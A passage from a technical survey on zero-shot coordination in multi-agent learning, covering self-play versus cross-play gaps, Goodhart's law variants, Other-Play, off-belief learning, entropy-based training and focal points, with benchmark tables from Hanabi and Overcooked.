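| **Hanabi, 4 players** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 4 | 5,000 | Forkel and colleagues |
| **Hanabi, 5 players** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 5 | 5,000 | Forkel and colleagues |
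| **Yokai, 9 cards** | 7.5 | 1.6 | 12 | 5,000 | Ruhdorfer and colleagues |
| **Overcooked V2, Demo Cook Simple** | 172 | 36 | 10 | 500 per pairing | Gessler and colleagues |
| **Overcooked V2, Grounded Coordination Simple** | 154 | −55 | 10 | 500 per pairing | Gessler and colleagues |

In Hanabi, self-play scores hardly change as the number of players grows, but cross-play scores fall almost to zero, partly because more independent choices have to match. The scoring can also make the drop larger. Chirra and colleagues, for instance, give a team that loses all its lives a score of zero, however many cards it has already played.

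On Grounded Coordination Simple, scores vary far more between pairs in cross-play (standard deviation 124) than in self-play (10). Gessler and colleagues watched recordings of the games and found self-play agents signalling the recipe in arbitrary ways, for instance by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, the agents often stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Wrong deliveries can lose points, so an average score can fall below zero.

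Chirra and colleagues found the same pattern on two kitchen layouts they designed. On one layout, ordinary self-play agents averaged 90 with their training partners and 31 with other partners. On the second, they averaged 80 and 36.

### Return with training partners as a proxy

When researchers treat self-play return as evidence of cooperation, the proxy M is the return with training partners, and the goal G is the return with the partners that the agents will meet in use. For agent A,

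M = J(π¹, π²) and G = E[J(π¹, ρ²)],

where ρ² is the policy of a random partner from those that A will meet. The reward function is the same in both expressions and only the partner changes. In the usual Goodhart problem in reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward function itself is faulty.

Cross-play between runs of one method only estimates G, because future partners may not come from that method. The four Hanabi teams averaged 15.63 with each other's members, 13.60 with bots trained on human games, and 3.96 with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions, although two copies of that bot average 21.05 together.

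*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes a collapse in the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal it stands for. The paper distinguishes four variants, and the three-action game is simple enough to test each of them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the proxy. If a designer trains a hundred teams and keeps the one with the best score over a few games, part of that score is luck. Luck affects any benchmark to some extent, but it cannot explain the gap in the three-action game, where the payoffs are exact. Regressional Goodhart also predicts a much milder result, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's model the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, so selecting for a higher proxy still raises the expected goal. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed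 with equal variance, the expected goal rises by half a point for every point of the proxy.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different goals. The standard example is the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Agents that share a reward gain nothing by corrupting the measure, so this variant does not apply to them.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which can raise scores on two tests while making each score a worse predictor of the other. Self-play is similar because one training run shapes both the agent and the partner it is tested with. When B moves towards action 1 to suit A, M rises, but A's future partners do not change. Causal Goodhart can occur without uncertainty or misunderstanding,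 so it can apply even when the designer knows the game's full payoff table.

However, the gap can appear without any intervention. Suppose a designer draws joint policies for the three-action game at random, trains none of them, and keeps those with a self-play return above 1. In every remaining pair, both agents lean towards action 1 or both lean towards action 2, because no other joint policy can earn more than 1. The selected population therefore contains the two incompatible conventions.

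That points to extremal Goodhart, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. A joint policy that treats actions 1 and 2 alike earns as much with its mirror image as with itself, so among such policies M is a reliable guide to G. But these policies can earn at most 1. To earn more, an optimiser has to favour one of the two actions, and M then stops being a reliable guide to G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

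Extremal Goodhart is the closest of the four variants of Goodhart's law, but it doesn't explain why agents fail with unfamiliar partners. A committed agent still earns 2 with any partner that made the same commitment. Team score is a misleading measure of cooperation here because agents can reach the maximum in two equally good ways.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), a later paper by one of the two authors, deals with several optimisers at once. Manheim says that a coordination failure occurs when "multiple agents clash despite having potentially compatible goals". This covers more than the failures in the matching game. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and use their remaining money to exploit it. Suppose that two agents have 10 each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and keeps 9.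 If both bid 5, each still gets half but keeps only 5. This waste can occur even when the agents have identical reward functions. The outcomes are not equally good, because everyone would be better off if they all bid less.

Manheim also describes a feedback loop that resembles self-play more closely. A system predicts more crime in an area, police go there and record more crime, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. Manheim suspects that systems trained by self-play are especially prone to such loops. In the three-action game, if A slightly favours action 1, B learns to play 1, which makes A's preference correct. Manheim writes elsewhere in the paper that training agents together with a single goal leads "perforce" to cooperative behaviour. In Hanabi, agents that trained together do cooperate, but four players from four separate runs average 0.31, even though all were trained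 on the same goal.

### Teams that stay together

If a team will work exactly as it trained, M and G are the same number and Goodhart's law does not apply. A warehouse operator who installs every part of one trained joint policy should therefore choose the policy with the highest self-play return. In the three-action game, that operator gets 2 and would get only 1 from agents that play 3. The Hanabi teams' scores are also close to the best possible, since Forkel and colleagues note that no policy can score 25 in every game.

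This objection is sound, but it applies only to teams that stay intact. If the operator later replaces one robot with one from a new training run, neither run's self-play return measures how well the mixed team performs.

### Poor coverage or incompatible conventions

Another objection is that the gap is ordinary overfitting or distribution shift. An agent trained with only one partner has seen only the situations that partner creates, and may behave badly in others. Gessler and colleagues show that this alone can produce a large gap.

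Their demonstration is a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls one odd-numbered bulb and one even-numbered bulb, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal, for a reward of 10 if right and −10 if wrong. Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed.

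Ten pairs trained by independent Q-learning succeeded in self-play but failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

The guessing game formally has incompatible optima, since a Bob that knows only some of the bulbs is optimal with one Alice and fails with another. A Bob that can read every bulb avoids this problem and earns just as much in self-play. In the three-action game, however, the policy that works with every partner earns only half the best self-play return.

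Gessler and colleagues then examined the original Overcooked, in which agents see the whole kitchen. The researchers had agents from different runs play together, saved every tenth state and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention, but they did practise in situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. The researchers later repeated the test on Overcooked V2.

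| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Extra states: self-play | Extra states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Original: Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Original: Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| **V2: Demo Cook Simple** | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| **V2: Demo Cook Wide** | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 |
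| **V2: Grounded Coordination Simple** | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| **V2: Grounded Coordination Ring** | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| **V2: Test-Time Simple** | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| **V2: Test-Time Wide** | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |

On the three layouts shown here, the extra states cut the combined gap from 283 points to 123, so more than half of it came from unfamiliar situations. Ordinary agents had almost no gap on the original game's other two layouts. Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed on every layout, which is true of Forced Coordination but overstated for Coordination Ring, where 71 points remain. A study that relied on that benchmark alone could easily mistake poor coverage for a clash of conventions.

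The same treatment helps much less in Overcooked V2. It helps most on Demo Cook Simple, where one agent must show the other which recipe to cook by putting an ingredient in the pot. That action is part of cooking the dish, so a partner could interpret it without prior agreement. In the Test-Time layouts, agents have no such signal and learn only from feedback on their deliveries. Cross-play scores there stay below zero.

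Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, write that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, though not what it was. The guessing game shows that a drop is not enough to establish that there was a convention. Fukushima and Puphal also look for conventions more directly. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculate the chance that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the predicted failure rate with the actual one.

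For agents trained to read hints literally, actual failures were 1.57 percentage points below the prediction. The difference was 21.68 points for the agents trained to read the most into their partners' actions, and 26.16 points in human games. Human players' largest advantage over the agents came from hints that touched one card but referred to another. Fukushima and Puphal caution that a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a positive difference. They did not apply the measure to ordinary self-play agents, so their results do not show how much of the Hanabi gap in the first table comes from coverage and how much from convention.

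Distribution shift and Goodhart's law can both explain the same failure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart as a form of what statisticians call out-of-sample prediction. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy. In the three-action game, the agents observe nothing and each could know the whole payoff table, so there are no unfamiliar states, and more practice with the same partner would not help. Training with equal numbers of partners from both conventions would help, because the agent would learn to play 3. In the matching game, that training would not help, because both actions would average 5.

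### Whether the goal gets worse

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reserves the strong form for cases where the goal falls towards its minimum. It also adds a benign form, in which the proxy becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

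Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the law only when the true return first rises and then falls as the proxy improves. They optimised imperfect reward functions in small single-agent environments and found this pattern in 19.3% of their experiments. Since most experiments showed no such drop, a gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough to show that training did harm.

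The matching game is an example of the weak form, because training doubles the self-play return but does not change the average return with agents from other runs.

The three-action game can produce the full rise and fall. Suppose that both agents in each run start with nearly equal probabilities for the three actions and follow the exact gradient of the shared return. In half the runs, both agents' initial probability of action 1 is 0.01 higher than that of action 2, and in the other half it is 0.01 lower.

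| Stage of training | Favoured action | Its mirror image | Action 3 | Self-play | Average cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| **Highest cross-play** | 37% | 0% | 63% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| **End** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

Self-play and cross-play returns both rise at first because the agents learn to play 3. Then their small preference for one convention grows. Once an agent has dropped the mirror-image action and plays its favourite with probability c, self-play is 1 + c² and average cross-play is 1 − c², so any further gain in self-play comes with an equal loss in cross-play. Average cross-play ends at 0, which is also the lowest average return any policy can get against an even mixture of the two conventions, so the effect is strong by either definition. Stopping training at the right moment would preserve most of the benefit, but a designer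 with a single run sees only the self-play return, which keeps rising.

Self-play training improves cross-play in some benchmark settings, but in others it leaves mixed pairs scoring worse than if they did nothing. Random Hanabi agents would soon lose all their lives, so a two-player cross-play score of 15.63 means that self-play training greatly improved the goal, though far less than it improved the proxy. With four or five players, almost none of the improvement carries over to cross-play. In Overcooked V2, two agents that stood still would score 0, but mixed pairs of ordinarily trained agents score below 0 on four of the six layouts. These are all final scores, so cross-play may have been higher earlier in training.

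### More capable optimisers

A November 2026 comparison by Chirra and colleagues comes closer to varying the strength of optimisation. They used coding agents, which are large language models that write a policy as a computer program, test it and revise it. They gave models of different general ability the six Overcooked V2 layouts, with instructions to maximise the return in self-play in one condition and with independently written partners in the other. The time limit and tools were the same in both conditions.

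Among models told to maximise self-play, the more capable ones earned higher self-play returns and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play returns. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to the more capable models being better able to exploit specialised conventions.

Better programmers widened the gap, which makes poor coverage a less likely explanation for it. If the gap came mainly from programs that could not handle unfamiliar situations, better programmers should have narrowed it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a capable programmer asked only for self-play performance may reasonably leave out cases that never arise in self-play.

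The safest conclusion is that better optimisation of the self-play return did not carry over fully to other partners. A wider gap does not necessarily mean that cross-play got worse. If self-play rose from 100 to 150 and cross-play from 80 to 100, the gap would grow from 20 to 50 even though both scores improved. The models also differ in more than how hard they optimise, so moving from a weaker to a stronger one is not the same as training one system for longer.

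Under the second instruction, which was to work well with independently written partners, the more capable models achieved higher cross-play returns, although they could test their programs only in self-play. The earlier gap was therefore not a limit on what the models could do. On Grounded Coordination Simple, ordinary self-play training had produced averages of 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, while programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote under the second instruction averaged 138 and 137. The researchers also chose the program with the highest score under the self-play instruction, but let the model choose under the second. Choosing by self-play score is part of the same problem, because it also favors conventions that only one pair shares.

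## Choosing among equal optima by symmetry

Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for unfamiliar partners did well on a layout where ordinary training had failed, so agents can sometimes avoid depending on conventions that only one pair shares. One way to do this is to avoid arbitrary choices. If nothing in a problem favours one of several equivalent options, an agent should not count on an independently produced partner to pick the same one. Researchers developed this principle for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with such a partner at the first meeting.

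### Relabellings that change nothing

Forkel and colleagues use a small guessing game to show which options count as equivalent. Alice sees a cat or a dog with equal probability. She can send Bob the signal "on" or "off" with no penalty, reveal the pet and reduce the reward by 3, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. After a signal or a reveal, Bob can either guess the pet, for a reward of 10 if right and −10 if wrong, or bail out for a reward of 1.

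The team can earn 10 in two ways, because "on" can mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse. If Alice follows one code and Bob the other, Bob guesses wrong every time and they get −10.

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling φ of its states, actions and observations that leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. In the notation for Dec-POMDPs, this requires that

- b₀(φ(s)) = b₀(s);
- T(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = T(s, a, s′);
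- O(φ(o) | φ(a), φ(s′)) = O(o | a, s′);
- R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a).

One symmetry of the guessing game swaps "cat" and "dog" everywhere: in the state, in what Alice sees, in what Bob sees after a reveal, and in Bob's guesses. Another swaps "on" and "off". Making both swaps is also a symmetry, as is making neither.

A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into a relabelled policy φ(π), which takes action φ(a) after history φ(h) with the same probability that π takes a after h. For example, swapping the two pets turns the code "on means cat" into "on means dog". A policy is symmetry-equivariant if every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged. Such a policy makes no arbitrary choice between equivalent options.

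In the guessing game, an equivariant Alice must send "on" as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the signal. But Bob can still say "cat" when he sees a cat and "dog" when he sees a dog, because swapping the names leaves this rule unchanged. In the best equivariant joint policy, therefore, Alice reveals the pet and Bob names it, for a return of 7.

### Other-Play and the lever game

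Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned the principle into a training method. Instead of the self-play return J(π¹, π²), Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry that the algorithm draws uniformly at random. In the guessing game, two of the four symmetries leave the code "on means cat" intact and two reverse it, so its Other-Play return is (10 + 10 − 10 − 10)/4 = 0. Revealing the pet earns 7 under all four.

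Training works as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries.
2. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a separate random relabelling for each agent.
3. Each agent sees the game through its own relabelling, and the algorithm translates its actions back before carrying them out.
4. An ordinary learning method updates the policies from the shared reward.

Relabelling both agents in the same way changes nothing, so only the difference between their relabellings matters. The procedure therefore has the same effect as leaving A alone and relabelling B.

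Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, since this earns the most with a training partner. Because the nine are interchangeable, agents from separate runs choose the same one only a ninth of the time, and their average reward is about 0.11. Under Other-Play, random relabelling spreads the partner's choice over all nine, so pulling any one of them earns an average of about 0.11 in training too. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so pulling it earns 0.9 both in training and with another Other-Play agent.

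A better objective does not guarantee that learners will reach its maximum. If B starts by pulling all ten levers equally often, the 0.9 lever earns A an average of 0.09, while each of the others earns 0.1. Independent learners that start this way would drift away from the 0.9 lever, which becomes A's best choice only when B pulls it more than about 11% of the time. In Hu and colleagues' test, which used joint-action learning and exact gradients over 30 runs, the agents did settle on the 0.9 lever.

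The choice also depends on the partner using the same method. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play agent that pulls one of the other nine. Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is an equilibrium between designers, because if one designer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too.

### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, renaming the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for the game, and to a version of SAD in which agents also learn to predict whether their own cards are playable. For each method, they trained twelve agents, three with each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

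| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by about 13 points without the auxiliary task and 4 points with it, and lowered self-play scores by at most 0.04 points. One SAD agent trained without Other-Play hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". In a small test, human players also scored higher with an Other-Play agent (15.75) than with a self-play agent (9.15).

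SAD with Other-Play still scored almost nine points less in cross-play than in self-play. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention is as arbitrary as the others, but it treats all colours alike, so shuffling colours during training cannot remove it.

Later tests of Other-Play were less favourable. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, adding it lowered average cross-play from 13.6 to 11.9 for independent Q-learning, from 7.7 to 6.1 for VDN and from 14.1 to 11.4 for SAD. The standard errors are about one point, so only the fall for SAD is clearly larger than the noise. A cruder method, replacing 20% of the partner's actions with random ones late in training, raised the three original averages to 15.7, 11.4 and 14.7.

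The baselines also differ widely. SAD without Other-Play averaged 2.5 points in one paper and 14.1 in the other, and Hu and colleagues mention a published SAD agent that averaged 21 with partners that differed only in their random seed. Part of the difference may come from the mix of network designs in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Because the baselines vary this much, the gain of 13 points is a poor guide to how much Other-Play would improve another method.

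A designer must also know the symmetries in advance. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but finding all the symmetries of an arbitrary Dec-POMDP is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) proposes learning a larger set of relabellings that preserve the expected return but may alter the game's dynamics. Other-Play with this larger set trains an agent to be compatible with more policies. Forkel and colleagues caution that learned symmetries are only approximate and that the search may miss some.

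A designer who knows the symmetries can also build them into the agent's network. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) proposes an architecture that prevents agents from learning policies that break the symmetries.

### When Other-Play has several optima

Hu and colleagues' equilibrium argument assumes that only one joint policy maximises the Other-Play objective. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this assumption can be false. They formalised the setting as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same Dec-POMDP with independently randomised labels, trains a joint policy on it and keeps only one agent from it. These agents then play together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning algorithm that yields the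 highest reward when every designer uses it.

Their counterexample is the two-stage lever game, in which agents that match by chance in the first round can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. After a mismatch, they must pick at random again. With a reward of 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, both rules have an expected return of ½. Both are optimal under Other-Play, since no symmetry of the game turns repeating into switching. A pair that mixes the two rules has an expected return of −½. If half of all training runs learn each rule, cross-play averages 0, the same as random play.

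Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking function. Each designer trains K joint policies with Other-Play, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The score comes from a neural network with random weights, which assigns a number to each possible history of play. All designers use the same random seed for this network, so they rank policies in the same way. To keep the scores independent of labels, the method replaces names with numbers that record the order in which the names first appear. It then averages over relabellings and over the order of the agents. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking function solves the label-free coordination problem.

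In the two-stage game, a designer misses the preferred rule only if all K policies use the other one. If training produces both rules equally often, this happens with probability 2⁻ᴷ, and average cross-play with accurate scores would be ½(1 − 2¹⁻ᴷ)². That is 0 for one policy, 0.125 for two, 0.38 for four and 0.49 for eight. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 joint policies, divided them into ten sets of 32, and tried 20 different seeds for the scoring network. Tie-breaking brought cross-play close to its theoretical maximum in this game and in a second one.

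The second game has three rounds. In each of the first two, both agents choose one of two levers, earning 1 if they choose the same one and −1 otherwise. In the third, the first agent has a task of its own, which gives the two agents different roles. After a mismatch in the first round, they can guarantee a match in the second if one switches levers and the other stays. Because their roles differ, an optimal policy can specify who switches, but there is no reason in the game to choose one agent over the other.

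Suppose the agents always repeat a successful match. Their average reward in the second round is then 1 if they agree about who switches after a mismatch, 0 if they disagree, and ½ if they instead choose at random. Treutlein and colleagues consider random choice the more sensible policy for strangers, but Other-Play never learns it because random choice earns less than an agreed choice, and tie-breaking cannot select it either.

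Treutlein and colleagues therefore reject their own formal problem as a description of zero-shot coordination. Its optimal solution depends on an arbitrary tie-break, which is the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. Designers who can share a random seed could also agree on many other conventions. A preference for simplicity would be less arbitrary and might favour repeating over switching, but not every game has such a natural choice. They propose that designers should be able to share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, and acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

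### Fixing how agents read each other's actions

Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need a list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them with a fixed reference policy, usually a random one, but assumes that both will follow the policy being trained from now on.

In the guessing game, if Alice acted at random, she would send "on" equally often for a cat and for a dog. Bob therefore learns nothing from the signal and bails out for a reward of 1, because guessing would earn 0 on average. Revealing the pet informs Bob regardless of why Alice does it, so she does best by revealing, for a return of 7. The two cannot develop a code during training, because Bob's interpretation of the signals does not depend on how Alice learns to use them.

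Reading every action this literally wastes information. A second level of training therefore uses the first level's policy as its reference. If a literal-minded partner chooses to hint at a card, a Hanabi player at this level can infer that the card is probably playable. Further levels repeat this step. Forkel and colleagues' own version scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play after six levels. The method cannot help in the matching game, where the agents choose at the same time and have no actions to interpret.

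K-level reasoning, an older idea from research on human decisions, also builds up from a random player. A level-1 player gives the best response to a random partner, a level-2 player to a level-1 partner, and so on. Here, though, each player assumes its partner is one level below it in future actions as well as past ones.

This can leave gaps in what the agents learn. In the guessing game, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random after a reveal, which would give an average return of about −2.7, so Alice bails out. A level-2 Bob trains with this Alice and never sees a revealed pet, so it does not learn how to respond to one. In the lever game, a level-1 player picks one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, because each has an expected return of 0.1 with a random partner, compared with 0.09 for the 0.9 lever. Players at higher levels copy that arbitrary choice.

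Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi before they settled on Other-Play. Across five levels, cross-play scores never exceeded 2.5 points. Brandon Cui and colleagues later got much better results by training all levels at the same time.

### High entropy and a single joint policy

Forkel and colleagues obtained the same kind of compatibility by changing one number in ordinary policy-gradient training. These methods usually include a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is:

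Ent(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

The entropy bonus is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α sets its weight.

Their theorem covers policies that store a separate number θ for every action after every history and choose each action with probability proportional to e^θ. Every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, reaches the same symmetry-equivariant joint policy from every starting point.

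The matching game shows why. Let a match be worth 1, and let p and q again be the probabilities that A and B play 0. With the entropy bonus, the gradient is zero for A when

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(2q − 1)/α)),

and for B when the same equation holds with p and q exchanged. At α = 0.4 there are three solutions. Both agents toss a fair coin, both play 0 about 86% of the time, or both play 1 about 86% of the time. Once α exceeds 0.5, only the coin toss remains. The bonus for randomness, which has a single peak, now outweighs the reward for agreeing on one action.

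Relabelling a game by one of its symmetries turns any stationary point into a stationary point. If the game has only one, every symmetry must therefore leave it unchanged.

The resulting policy may be too random to be useful, so Forkel and colleagues add a greedy step after training, in which each agent always takes its most likely action and picks at random among exact ties. In the game with a safe third action, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. At α = 1.2, each agent plays the safe action 44% of the time and each of the other two actions 28% of the time, for an average return of about 0.69. After the greedy step, both agents always play the safe action and earn 1.

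The theorem does not cover the noisy, finite steps of real training. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for such steps, but an erratum withdrew the claim, which is now a conjecture.

The kind of entropy bonus matters too. The one in the theorem, which resembles the usual bonus in PPO, rewards randomness in the current choice only. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also credits a choice for the randomness it makes possible later, which can have the opposite effect. Forkel and colleagues extend the three-action game so that a reward of 2 leads to another round, in which each agent chooses among ten actions that all pay 0. Two agents that always play action 1 first and then choose at random have a total entropy of 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. Agents that choose at random throughout reach the extra round only two times in nine and average about 3.2. A larger α therefore strengthens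 the incentive to settle on one of the two conventions.

### Where high entropy fails

Even the right kind of bonus can make good cooperation impossible. In the guessing game, however, the method finds the best equivariant policy when α is between 8.1 and 8.5. At α = 8.3, a Bob that sees the pet names it correctly about 70% of the time, bails out 24% of the time and guesses wrong 6% of the time. Bob's average reward is 6.6, and subtracting 3 for revealing the pet leaves 3.6. Alice would get only 1 by bailing out, so she favours revealing, and the greedy step removes Bob's mistakes.

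If revealing reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3, it is worth −1.4 to Alice during training, so she learns to bail out. Revealing would still earn 2 with a reliable Bob, but no value of α leads to that policy, because the agents develop a private code when α is low and Bob is too unreliable when it is high.

High entropy can also stop agents from favouring one of several equivalent options without leading them to the option that stands out. Forkel and colleagues give a game in which two agents earn 3 for matching on action 1 or action 2, 2 for matching on action 3, and nothing otherwise. With a high α, actions 1 and 2 are equally likely and action 3 is less likely, so after the greedy step the agents choose between 1 and 2 at random and average 1.5. They would earn 2 by always playing 3. Similarly, in the lever game, agents above the threshold pull the 0.9 lever slightly less often than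 each of the others, so after the greedy step they choose among the nine other levers at random.

High entropy makes the runs of the two-stage lever game compatible, but it again lowers the reward. Choosing at random in both rounds is always a stationary point of that game, so it is the only one above the threshold. The agents then average 0 instead of the ½ they could have earned by agreeing to repeat.

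Results on the larger benchmarks were much better. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Hanabi players | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

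With two players, the score rose by 9 points, while the self-play score fell by only 0.03. With five players, the self-play score fell by about 0.8. A two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning, which scored slightly lower.

The size of the two-player gain is uncertain because each average comes from only four runs. Another four runs with the same low coefficient averaged 22.78 in cross-play. The gains with more players are too large for such variation to affect them much.

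Raising the coefficient is not enough either. PPO estimates how good an action was from both the rewards that followed and a critic's predictions. With α = 0.05 and more weight on the critic, the two-player self-play score stayed at 24.43 but the cross-play score fell to 7.94. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a critic's errors can make one of several equivalent actions look better, and that the agents then learn to prefer it. When the estimate was not corrected by the critic's later predictions, both scores dropped to about 15.

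In Overcooked, cross-play after the greedy step sometimes kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.4 or more, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1. In Yokai, however, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. A small gap alone is therefore not evidence of good coordination.

### The return that a team gives up

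Agents that refuse to make arbitrary choices lose much more reward in some of the small games than in others. In the table below, mixed pairs come from teams that each reached an optimum in self-play, with the teams split evenly among the available conventions.

| Game | Optimal team | Mixed pairs | Best equivariant policy | High entropy, then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game, match worth 1** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
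| **Ten levers** | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| **Safe third action** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Matches worth 3, 3 and 2** | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Guessing game, reveal costs 3** | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| **Guessing game, reveal costs 8** | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Whether avoiding arbitrary choices is worth the lost return depends on how often the agents will meet partners from other runs. Let V be the return of an optimal team, X the average return of pairs drawn from different runs, and E the return of the best equivariant policy. If all designers follow the same approach, avoiding arbitrary choices gives a higher average return when the share of meetings with partners from other runs exceeds (V − E)/(V − X). This share is 11% for the levers, 30% for the guessing game where revealing loses less reward, 50% for the game with a safe action, and 80% for the guessing game where revealing loses more.

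In the matching game, it is 100%, because an agent that refuses to choose arbitrarily earns no more with strangers and only half as much with a familiar partner.

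## Choosing among equal optima by shared knowledge or by interaction

Avoiding arbitrary choices does not help in the matching game. To do better than a coin toss, strangers need information that is not in the payoff table. They may already share it, for example because they have all heard "heads or tails" said in that order. Otherwise, they may be able to create it by playing together for a while.

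### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by picking the option that stands out, which economists now call a focal point. Schelling tested the idea informally on small groups. In one task, two players won if they both named heads or both named tails. In the first role, 16 of 22 people chose heads, and in the second, 15 of 22 did. In another task, three players won if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order. In the three roles, 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people answered "ABC".

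Random pairs from the first task would match 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. In the letter task, a random trio would all write "ABC" 55% of the time, compared with a 3% chance of agreement if each person picked one of the six orders at random. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later confirmed the basic effect in controlled experiments with money at stake.

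Focal points of this kind depend on labels. Other-Play shuffles the labels during training, so its agents cannot use them, but language models can. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had several models write programs for a small signalling game with two equally good codes and a safe fallback. The programs coordinated almost perfectly because the models independently paired A with 1 and C with 2. Symmetry-based methods choose the fallback in this game and receive less reward.

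Labels can also make coordination harder. In another of the paper's games, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a big red arrow next to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. The payoffs alone would have singled out one lever, but the arrow gave the agents a second plausible choice, so they could fail to coordinate.

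### Lewis on convention

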